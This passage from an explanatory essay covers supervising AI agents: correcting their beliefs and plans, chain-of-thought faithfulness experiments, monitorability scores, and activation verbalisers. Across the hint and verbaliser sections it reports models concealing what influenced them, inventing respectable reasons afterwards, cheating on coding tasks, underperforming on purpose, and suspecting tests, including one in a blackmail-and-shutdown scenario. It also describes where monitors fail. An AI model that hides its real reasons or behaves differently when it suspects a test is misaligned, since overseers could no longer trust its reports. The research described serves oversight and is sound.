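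But hardly any user will correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with 50 named concepts and an extra channel for whatever the concepts missed. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the training that *In Defense* proposes, the models' average error was slightly lower after all 50 corrections than before any, but in 91.2% of the orders it rose above its starting level at some point.

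Verghese and colleagues penalized models during training for any correction that increased the error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while the models still identified about 78% of the birds. The harm was usually small, and the penalty reduced the average size of the worst case by 93%. A supervisor who makes a few true corrections to such a model is therefore unlikely to do much damage, but she can't assume that each one helps.

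They suggest that a partial correction gives the predictor a combination of values absent from its training data, because the extra channel and the uncorrected features do not change. Harm was more common when the 50 features explained less about the species.

An office agent could face a similar problem if the supervisor changes the number of users to 14 but leaves "everyone assigned to A has left" in place, since the two statements contradict each other. These experiments used image classifiers, and a language model may handle a contradiction better or worse. Correcting the directory entry and having the agent read it again would be safer than editing one sentence, because the related beliefs could then change together.

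### Editing a plan

A plan may be easier to correct than a belief, because each step is an instruction and the supervisor can see what an edit would change. *Magentic-UI* (2025), by the designers of the Microsoft system from the third section, tested human help by having a language model play the user. The agent alone succeeded on 30.3% of 162 questions that required browsing, reading files or running code. Its success rate rose to 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and to 51.9% with one that was no stronger than the agent but had a human-written plan for each task.

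The plan doesn't account for all of this gain. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and answered the question itself when the agent had no answer. The user with the written plans supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, or about 29, while the whole gain over the agent working alone was about 35 tasks. If most of those 29 answers were right, feedback on the plan contributed little. Despite the designers' precautions, this user also revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agent finished. Real supervisors seldom have a written solution to work from.

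The paper also reports on 12 people who used the system for an hour. Many edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add preferences, and four said the agent followed plans faithfully. Changes during the run worked less reliably. One participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and did not adapt when she added an option. Four asked for a way to go back to a finished step, change it and run the task again from there. This would help when the supervisor notices a false belief only after the agent has taken several steps that depend on it.

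*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight, with a GPT-3.5 agent in a simulation. The four groups differed in whether people could edit the agent's plan and whether they could approve, comment on or replace each action as it came up. Three of the six plans had flaws.

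Involvement helped people fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out. In some tasks, though, it made the plan worse, which is unsurprising because three of the plans were already correct and edits could not improve them. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions.

Taking part in the planning did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. The researchers counted trust as well calibrated when a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. They suspect that plausible plans misled people. If so, letting people edit a plan would help little, because they wouldn't notice what needed fixing.

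In the experiment, the agent could also miss part of a correction because it turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action. If a person wrote two actions into a step, the agent might drop one. For example, if the supervisor of the office agent added "check who uses it first" to the step "cancel A", her words would appear in the plan, but the agent might cancel A without checking. She would have to look at the record of what it did to find out.

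### What if the supervisor is wrong?

Suppose the 14 "users" of licence A are test accounts that log in automatically every night. Then the agent was right that nobody used it, and the supervisor has replaced a true belief with a false one. If her correction passes the tests for uptake, persistence and containment, the agent will be reliably wrong about A. These tests measure how well she controls the agent, whether or not she is right. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic partly because they assume that experts never misidentify a feature.

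A false correction can spread just as a true one does. When BeliefBank gave its model an earlier wrong answer, "a poodle is not a mammal", as a reminder, the model changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. Locking the supervisor's entries would protect her false corrections along with the true ones, and the solver would then have to flip correct beliefs to fit the false ones.

Whether her corrections help overall depends on how often the agent is wrong to begin with. Suppose it has beliefs about 100 licences and 10 are false. The supervisor fixes 8 of these but wrongly changes 5 of the 90 true ones. If the agent accepts everything, 2 + 5 = 7 beliefs are false, which is a modest improvement. Now suppose a better agent has only 2 false beliefs, and she makes mistakes at the same rates:

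- False beliefs she misses: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4
- True beliefs she spoils: (5 ÷ 90) × 98 = 5.4
- False beliefs afterwards: 5.8

The agent would end up with nearly three times as many false beliefs as if she had left it alone.

A good agent still shouldn't ignore her. It should follow an order such as "Don't cancel A" whether or not its evidence supports the order, but it can check a factual claim such as "A has 14 users." It could show her that all 14 accounts log in at 3 a.m. and ask whether she wants to keep her correction. If it silently dropped the correction, she would still believe it had worked. The interface should also store the old belief beside the new one, with her name and her source, so that somebody can reverse the change later.

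How carefully an agent should check a correction depends on what it will do as a result. Cancelling A wrongly would do far more damage than keeping it needlessly, so the agent can safely act at once on a correction that stops a cancellation and check the accounts afterwards. If the supervisor had instead changed "14 users" to "no users", the agent should check the login log before deleting anything.

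## How can a plausible description be false about the agent?

A description can be true of licence A and still misreport, in at least five ways, why the office agent cancelled it.

| How the description fails | What happened | What the panel shows |
|---|---|---|
| It omits the real reason | The agent cancelled A because the staff directory lists its users as gone | "A costs £4,000 a year" |
| It invents a reason | The agent went by the directory and never opened the login log | "No logins in 90 days" |
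| It justifies a choice already made | The agent picked A because it came first in the list, then opened the login log to find support | "No logins in 90 days" |
| It reports the input instead of the agent's state | The agent read the directory, disregarded it as out of date, and went by the login log | "All 12 users have left the company" |
| It goes stale | On Monday the agent went by the login log. On Tuesday it found the log incomplete and switched to the directory | Monday's sentence, "No logins in 90 days" |

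The invented reason is the easiest to catch, because the record shows that the agent never opened the log. An omission is harder to spot, because the price on the panel is correct and the record contains dozens of other facts that the agent might have used. When the agent justifies a choice it has already made, the record can seem to support the stated reason, since the agent opened the log and the log showed no logins. The only hint is the order of events, if the agent drafted the cancellation before it opened the log.

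A description is particularly likely to report the agent's input instead of its beliefs when a second model writes it. That model may read the same directory page as the agent and write whatever the page makes likely, without using any information from inside the agent. An activation verbaliser can make the same mistake, even though it reads the agent's activations. Stale descriptions are the easiest to fix, because software can timestamp each sentence and mark it as old once the agent has read something new.

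### Reasons learned from people playing Frogger

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately produced plausible reasons for an agent's behaviour, explaining it "as if a human had performed the behavior". They observed that people often can't say how they reached a decision and make up a plausible reason when pressed, and that listeners still learn something from it. They argued that an agent's explanations need not reflect its true decision-making either.

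In one study, an agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, and the researchers used 225 of their remarks to build a grammar that could generate similar sentences. They then trained a network to produce a suitable sentence from each move and the board before and after it. The network was not given the numbers an agent uses to compare possible moves. It produced the right kind of sentence 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common kind. A sentence counted as right if it matched what the grammar would generate for that situation, so the score measures how well the sentences suited the board, not whether they were true of the agent.

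Next, 53 people watched videos of three robots fetching food in a redecorated version of the game. The robots moved identically. One gave learned reasons, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one participant felt that it let them get into the robot's mind.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained networks directly on more than 2,000 explanations that 60 Frogger players had spoken after their moves. One network received a 7-by-7 window around the frog, about as much as a learning agent needed to play well. Another received the whole board and produced reasons that sounded more far-sighted, such as that moving right would leave more time to react to cars from either side. When people compared the two, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave the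 whole-board reasons and 15 preferred the other. But an agent that plays from the small window can't have taken account of a truck outside it, so the description people preferred could include facts the agent never had.

Human players made the moves in this study, so it couldn't test whether the sentences were faithful to an agent. Participants rated how well each reason helped them understand the agent's actions, and some did so by asking themselves whether they would have given the same reason. Explanations judged this way score well when the agent seems to think like the participant, but a supervisor most needs an explanation when the agent seems to think differently.

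### Changing the cause and reading the explanation

A better test, suggested in the first section, is to change something that might affect the action, such as the directory entry, and see whether the action changes. If it does, a faithful description should have mentioned that entry.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to language models' prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

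In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so a supervisor shouldn't treat length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

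Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the test counts its answer as influenced.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

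The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers that acknowledge the hint. Across the 12 models, it was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). It ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), with no clear link to model size. Models disclosed 79% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before.

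The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. Young scored the same answers with a second method, which searched for keywords and consulted a panel of three models only when the search found none. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 54% to 97%. A chain of thought that names the professor and then argues for C on other grounds would pass the keyword search but might not satisfy a stricter judge.

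DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model. Rates from different studies are therefore weak evidence of whether models are improving.

Which text the supervisor sees also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a supervisor who saw only that model's final answers would have seen no acknowledgment of the hints.

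### What does a disclosure rate leave out?

A disclosure rate ignores how often the hint works. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, use a measure that includes this:

share of all answers with hidden influence = share that follow the hint × (1 − disclosure rate)

Applied to two of Young's models, it gives roughly:

- Qwen3.5-27B: 44.6% × (1 − 0.683) = 14.1%
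- Seed-1.6-Flash: 22.4% × (1 − 0.397) = 13.5%

Qwen has a much better disclosure rate, but it follows hints twice as often, so a supervisor would face about the same amount of hidden influence from either model.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models acknowledged hints in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, although when asked afterwards they confirmed seeing the hint 99.4% of the time. But the 20.7% figure covers every trial with a hint, including any in which the model noticed the hint but ignored it and so had no influence to disclose.

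Young avoids this problem by counting only answers that changed, but this creates others. Each question was run only once without a hint, so some models might have switched to the hinted option even without the hint. The count also misses hints that changed a model's reasoning but not its answer, a limitation that *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes in its own definition. If the directory entry merely made the office agent more certain about cancelling A, this kind of test would find no influence.

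The hints in these tests were part of the question, but office agents get most of their information from tools. Gema and colleagues compared these two sources on 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and put identically worded information about the user's views in either the user's message or a tool result. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. A judge then checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the information.

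All 15 models stated this decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

These results may exaggerate how much the models hid. With only two sides to choose from, an answer can match the user's view by chance, and only 43% to 58% of the answers matched in each condition. Part of the gap could also exist because models ignored the tool results more often. Still, the office agent reads the staff directory through a tool, so the results give its supervisor a reason to worry about omissions.

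### Asking the agent afterwards

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the model's real reason for an answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the reason in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence at the start of each model's chain of thought, stating that the model must avoid Einstein because it hates humans. Across 50 such requests, the expected item stayed on the list 8% of the time for the two Qwen models and 26% for DeepSeek-R1.

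The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Gave the inserted reason when it was hatred of humans | Gave the inserted reason when it was a milder one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually invented a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The follow-ups seem to include some runs where the item stayed on the list, so the true rates may be somewhat higher, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The inserted sentence is also artificial, since no model wrote it unprompted.

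Even so, the experiment distinguishes the chain of thought from the later explanation, which a supervisor might treat as equivalent. Changing the chain of thought changed the answer. The later explanation had no effect on the answer and was usually false. If the supervisor asks the office agent why it cancelled A, she should compare its reply with the chain of thought it wrote beforehand.

### Monitorability

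A supervisor may need only part of the truth about an agent. OpenAI's December 2025 paper on monitorability defines it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", and Bürger and colleagues adopt this definition. The monitor can be a person, but in these experiments it is usually another language model. The property can be an influence (did the directory affect the choice of A?), part of the process (did the agent compare A with the protected list?) or an outcome (did the agent break a rule?).

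The calculation for influences starts from the same comparison as the hint experiments but allows for answers that would have occurred anyway. Suppose the office agent cancels A in 80 of 100 runs with the directory entry and in 20 of 100 without it. The descriptions cite the directory in 30 of the 80 cancellations.

- Smallest share of cancellations that the entry influenced: (80 − 20) ÷ 80 = 75%
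- Share that cite the directory: 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%
- Sensitivity: 37.5% ÷ 75% = 0.5 (with a maximum of 1)

The descriptions mention the entry's influence at most half as often as they should. The 75% is a minimum, because the entry may also have contributed to cancellations that the agent would have made without it. The calculation doesn't show which of the 80 cancellations depended on the entry, so it can only assess the descriptions as a group.

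A monitor could get perfect sensitivity by reporting the directory as an influence every time. The full score therefore also includes specificity, which is how often the monitor correctly reports no influence when there was none. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the score as sensitivity × specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a monitor that is right in 90% of the cases without an influence scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A monitor that always reports the directory has a specificity of zero, so its score is also zero. For tests that change the input, *Learning to Be Monitored* describes a version that combines two specificity figures in a geometric mean, a kind of average that falls to zero if either figure does.

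Bürger and colleagues don't measure specificity, because this kind of experiment usually can't establish that something had no influence. They acknowledge that a model could therefore score perfectly by saying that everything it read influenced it. A supervisor would learn little from that answer.

An incomplete description can score well if it contains what the monitor needs. Suppose the office agent's chain of thought never mentions the directory but includes the sentence "Skip the notice to users, because somebody might object." The supervisor still doesn't know why the agent chose A, but she knows enough to stop it. Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors reading chains of thought reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks. They also cite mixed results from monitors that tried to detect when models deliberately underperformed on tests.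 Deliberate wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, so the monitor has to find the reason behind them.

How much the chain of thought helps also depends on the monitor and on where the influence comes from. In Gema and colleagues' experiment, reading the chain of thought detectably improved the judgements of one monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the user's views appeared in the user's message, but not when they came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker monitor, benefited in both cases.

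### Do hard tasks force reasoning into the text?

Many hint experiments use questions that a model can answer without writing anything first. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that this explains the failures. If a model can settle on an answer internally, its chain of thought may only justify that answer. If the task is too hard for that, the model has to write out intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. On this view, supervisors should worry less about complicated schemes, because those are hard to carry out without writing them down. Bürger and colleagues report that monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect in Emmons's tests, where the written steps were necessary.

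They raise the objection from the first section themselves, that some influences can bypass the text even when the model needs it. They tested this by having a model sort thyroid patients into ten diagnoses using 22 facts such as age, sex and laboratory values. They considered only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. To measure the influence of the patient's sex, they compared up to 2,000 answers with and without the sentence that stated it.

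The patient's sex had the hidden influence described in the first section. A note that a doctor had queried the patient's thyroxine influenced at least 24% of the correct answers, and the chains of thought almost never gave either fact as a reason. Most of the influence apparently worked through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. To test whether the model instead let the fact tip the answer at the very end, the researchers took chains of thought written without the fact and revealed it only once the model had settled on its answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. The facts may have shifted many steps of the reasoning slightly, but Bürger and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

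They therefore propose a narrower version of Emmons's argument. A model is likely to reveal an influence if it needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to handling that influence. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. If the hypothesis is right, an office agent that planned to delete files and hide the deletion from their owners would probably have to write down some of the plan. But the agent could favour cancelling licences from small suppliers without writing down that preference.

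The reasoning a model needs to write out also changes as models improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many leading models did better at arithmetic when given meaningless filler text before answering, so some of their extra computation was not visible in the text.

### Supported by evidence, or behind the action?

Some researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" when the evidence doesn't support it, which is a different fault from being false about the agent. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, designed an agent that audits its own reasoning before it acts. In principle, each step gets a support score from 0 to 1, based on the task, the earlier steps and the evidence the agent has seen. A step that scores below 0.5 counts as unfaithful. The agent repairs only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds.

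In one example, the agent has to find how many people an arena seats. It estimates 3,500 to 4,000 and settles on 3,700. The audit flags this as a guess, and the agent replaces it with a figure from a source it can cite. But by the definition in the first section, the guess may have been a faithful description, because the agent may really have reached 3,700 that way.

Suppose the office agent cancels A because A's name resembles that of a program the company dropped last year. If it reports this reason, the description is faithful but the reason is poor. The first section gave the opposite case, a well-supported sentence about logins that played no part in the decision.

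Yuan and colleagues tested the audit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of the steps in an ordinary chain of thought lacked support, compared with 9% after auditing and repair. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because the researchers scored the results with the same kind of audit that guided the repairs. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 38.3% to 43.7%.

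But the repairs don't seem to account for the extra correct answers. When the researchers removed only the repair step, the agent got 44.0% right, although 38% of its steps lacked support. Repair made the reasoning look much better but left overall accuracy about the same. It may have corrected some answers and spoiled as many others, or many of the repaired steps may never have determined the answer.

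A repair can therefore remove a useful warning to the supervisor. If she reads that A's name resembles that of a program the company dropped, she can see that the agent has a poor reason for cancelling A. After an audit, she might read "no logins in 90 days" instead. That is better evidence about A, but if the agent had already settled on the cancellation, the new sentence only justifies that decision after the fact. Software could keep the original sentence in the record so that she can see what the audit replaced.

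## Can a model be trained to read out another model's internal state?

The agent itself wrote most of the descriptions in the last section, and it often left out its real reason or invented another. An activation verbaliser is a second language model, trained to describe the agent's activations in words. If the office agent decides to cancel licence A because of the staff directory, its activations may hold some trace of the directory even when its chain of thought doesn't, and a verbaliser might describe that trace. But the verbaliser can also write fluent sentences that the activations don't support.

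### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, called the target. The researchers run the target on some text, record its activations, and give the oracle a question with a placeholder for each one. Near the start of the oracle's network, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder:

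new activation = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

Here h is the oracle's activation and v is the target's. Each is a vector, a list of numbers with a direction and a length, and ‖ ‖ denotes the length. The software keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h. The oracle then answers in ordinary words.

It learns to do this from about a million examples of three tasks:

- Answering questions about the target's instructions. The target might have orders to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone.
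- Answering yes-or-no questions about a text the target has read, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came just before or after the recorded activations.

The answers to all three are in or near text that the target has processed. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether oracles could report things that appear in no text. They used 20 copies of a model that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, in which each copy gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining activations. In another game, where the target followed a coded instruction and kept it secret, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret.

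Oracles matched or beat the best method that doesn't use activations on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks. That method has the target model continue a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrong, and answer even when they have little information, because they weren't trained to express doubt.

The wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. If a supervisor asks "Did the agent rely on the staff directory?", the oracle can give a sensible reply about directories without using any information from the agent's activation.

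### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic. It uses two further copies of the target. A verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor, which sees only those paragraphs, tries to produce the original activation:

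activation → text → reconstructed activation

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction of h‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the loss with the error from ignoring the text and guessing the average activation every time:

FVE = 1 − (loss ÷ error from always guessing the average)

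If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The two models then train together, and the verbaliser gets more reward for text that the reconstructor can use. This raises the FVE to 0.6 to 0.8.

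The loss compares two lists of numbers and does not directly assess the text between them. The verbaliser could write "purple" for every activation involving the staff directory, and the score would be excellent if the reconstructor learned what "purple" meant. A false sentence also does not increase the loss if the reconstructor ignores it. The text stays readable mainly because of the warm start, along with a penalty for drifting too far during training. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

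A drawback of the warm start is that Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from the text alone, without access to any activations. The verbaliser therefore learned to imitate Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewording explanations without changing their meaning and giving the new versions to the reconstructor. If the explanations encoded information in word order or odd phrasing, rewording them should make the reconstruction much worse. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE a lot, but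 those changes also remove information.

These tests can miss a code that works by meaning. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "login log" for the staff directory, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. Translating the description into French would preserve the swap. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found similar false wording in small models trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, reconstruction came to depend on some false claims. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared, while true claims kept their effect. The first reconstructor had evidently learned a private code. Nobody has shown that this happens with large verbalisers.

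With large models, the explanations often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations against the text Opus had been reading. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training, even as the reconstruction score (fraction of variance explained, or FVE) rose, so a better score doesn't mean a more truthful explanation.

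The verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text are more often true than its claims about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims are also more likely to be true if they recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether any particular claim is true.

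For licence A, these rules of thumb would favour "the agent is thinking about whether people still use this software" over "the agent relied on a directory last updated in June", but the supervisor needs the specific detail in the second. The checks also cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can look up. Claims about the model's reasoning might be wrong more or less often, and there is no text to check them against.

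### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues most wanted to detect a model's suspicion that researchers are testing it. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

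Because no record can show whether the model suspected a test, the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the verbaliser's output shifted in the same direction. They had the verbaliser explain 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation mentioned a test.

- **Tests against real use.** The verbaliser flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the rate was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations.
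- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction to the model's activations that they had computed by comparing a prompt about being tested with a neutral one. This raised the measured awareness, and subtracting the direction lowered it.
- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

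Each of the three results has another possible explanation. Tests look different from real conversations, so a verbaliser that recovered only the style of the text could also tell them apart. Rewriting the prompts changes their style too, so the same explanation applies. Steering keeps the prompt the same, but it inserts "this is a test" into the activations that the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser might report the insertion whether or not the model came to believe it. Together, the results make it more likely that the verbaliser detects something related to suspicion, but they don't show that the model was suspicious in every flagged transcript.

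The percentages also depend on how much the researchers read. Suppose each explanation has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test for no good reason, and that these errors are independent:

- Reading 50 tokens: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = about 5% of transcripts flagged by mistake
- Reading 200 tokens: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = about 18%

Reading too few tokens can cause the opposite error, an undercount. In the blackmail test, the model openly voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the verbaliser flagged, apparently because the relevant sentence usually fell outside the 50 tokens that were read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believed it was in a test.

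### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The reconstructor makes a more direct experiment possible, because it can turn edited words back into an activation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They then did the following:

1. They changed the words connected with the rabbit rhyme, so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
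2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor.
3. They subtracted one resulting activation from the other, which left the direction from "rabbit" to "mouse".
4. They added this direction to the model's activation at the end of the line and let the model continue.

The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5. The autoencoder for Haiku 3.5 was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

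Pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" regardless of any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't supply an answer. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the explanation of the model's internal state at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting direction at that point only. This increased how often the model gave odd numbers, by more than a random direction did, so the model apparently used the changed information about rewards to choose its answer. But the behaviour is fragile. How often the model gave even numbers varied with the size of the reward, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

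These experiments give causal evidence that some of the words in an explanation correspond to a direction that can change what the model does. They don't show that the rest of the explanation is true. The rabbit explanation also quoted a line about "my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the prompt. Claims like this were in both versions of the explanation, so their effects largely cancelled out in the subtraction, and the edit could work whether or not they were true.

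The experiments are also a better test of the reconstructor than of the verbaliser. Anyone who read the reward formula could have written "even numbers are rewarded" and then changed it to "penalised". If that hand-written pair steered the model equally well, the success would be little evidence of how well the verbaliser had read the activation. A method that works half the time would also fail the uptake test from the fifth section as a way for a supervisor to correct an agent.

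### Could a reader of the transcript do as well?

A verbaliser may just recover the target's input text and answer from that. For example, if its output is that licence A's users have left the company, it may be repeating the directory page, which the supervisor can already open from the record.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model that saw only the input text matched or beat verbalisers that saw the activations on the tasks that researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. High scores on those tasks therefore don't show that a verbaliser has found anything in the target model's activations that couldn't be inferred from the input text. The paper adds that a verbaliser can draw on its own general knowledge.

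The guessing game is stronger evidence because the secret word never appears in the text. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, and then gave each model only a person's name. Their oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from openly available models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. So verbalisers can report some information that exists only inside the target model, though they miss most of it.

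A supervisor also needs to know whether the verbaliser adds anything to a careful reading of the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It nearly always did better when it read verbalisations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently contained clues that it didn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so a better reader could find the clues there.

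Their next test is closer to the supervisor's problem. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, then answered one in which the square marked a wrong answer. When Qwen got that question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to work out from the verbaliser's text whether the mark had caused the error. A supervisor would similarly want to know whether the agent would still cancel licence A if somebody corrected the directory.

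Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' attempts to improve the verbaliser helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a later experiment by Karvonen and others in which verbalisers were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. If this result holds more widely, a verbaliser can't replace the test of correcting the directory entry and running the agent again.

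### Which claims deserve trust?

Reconstruction scores don't help much with individual claims. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in a publicly released verbaliser's explanations to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test is insensitive and can miss claims that do matter. Still, the explanations as a whole reconstructed well, which suggests that the score reflects their gist. In this case, most of the details seem to have been absent from the activation.

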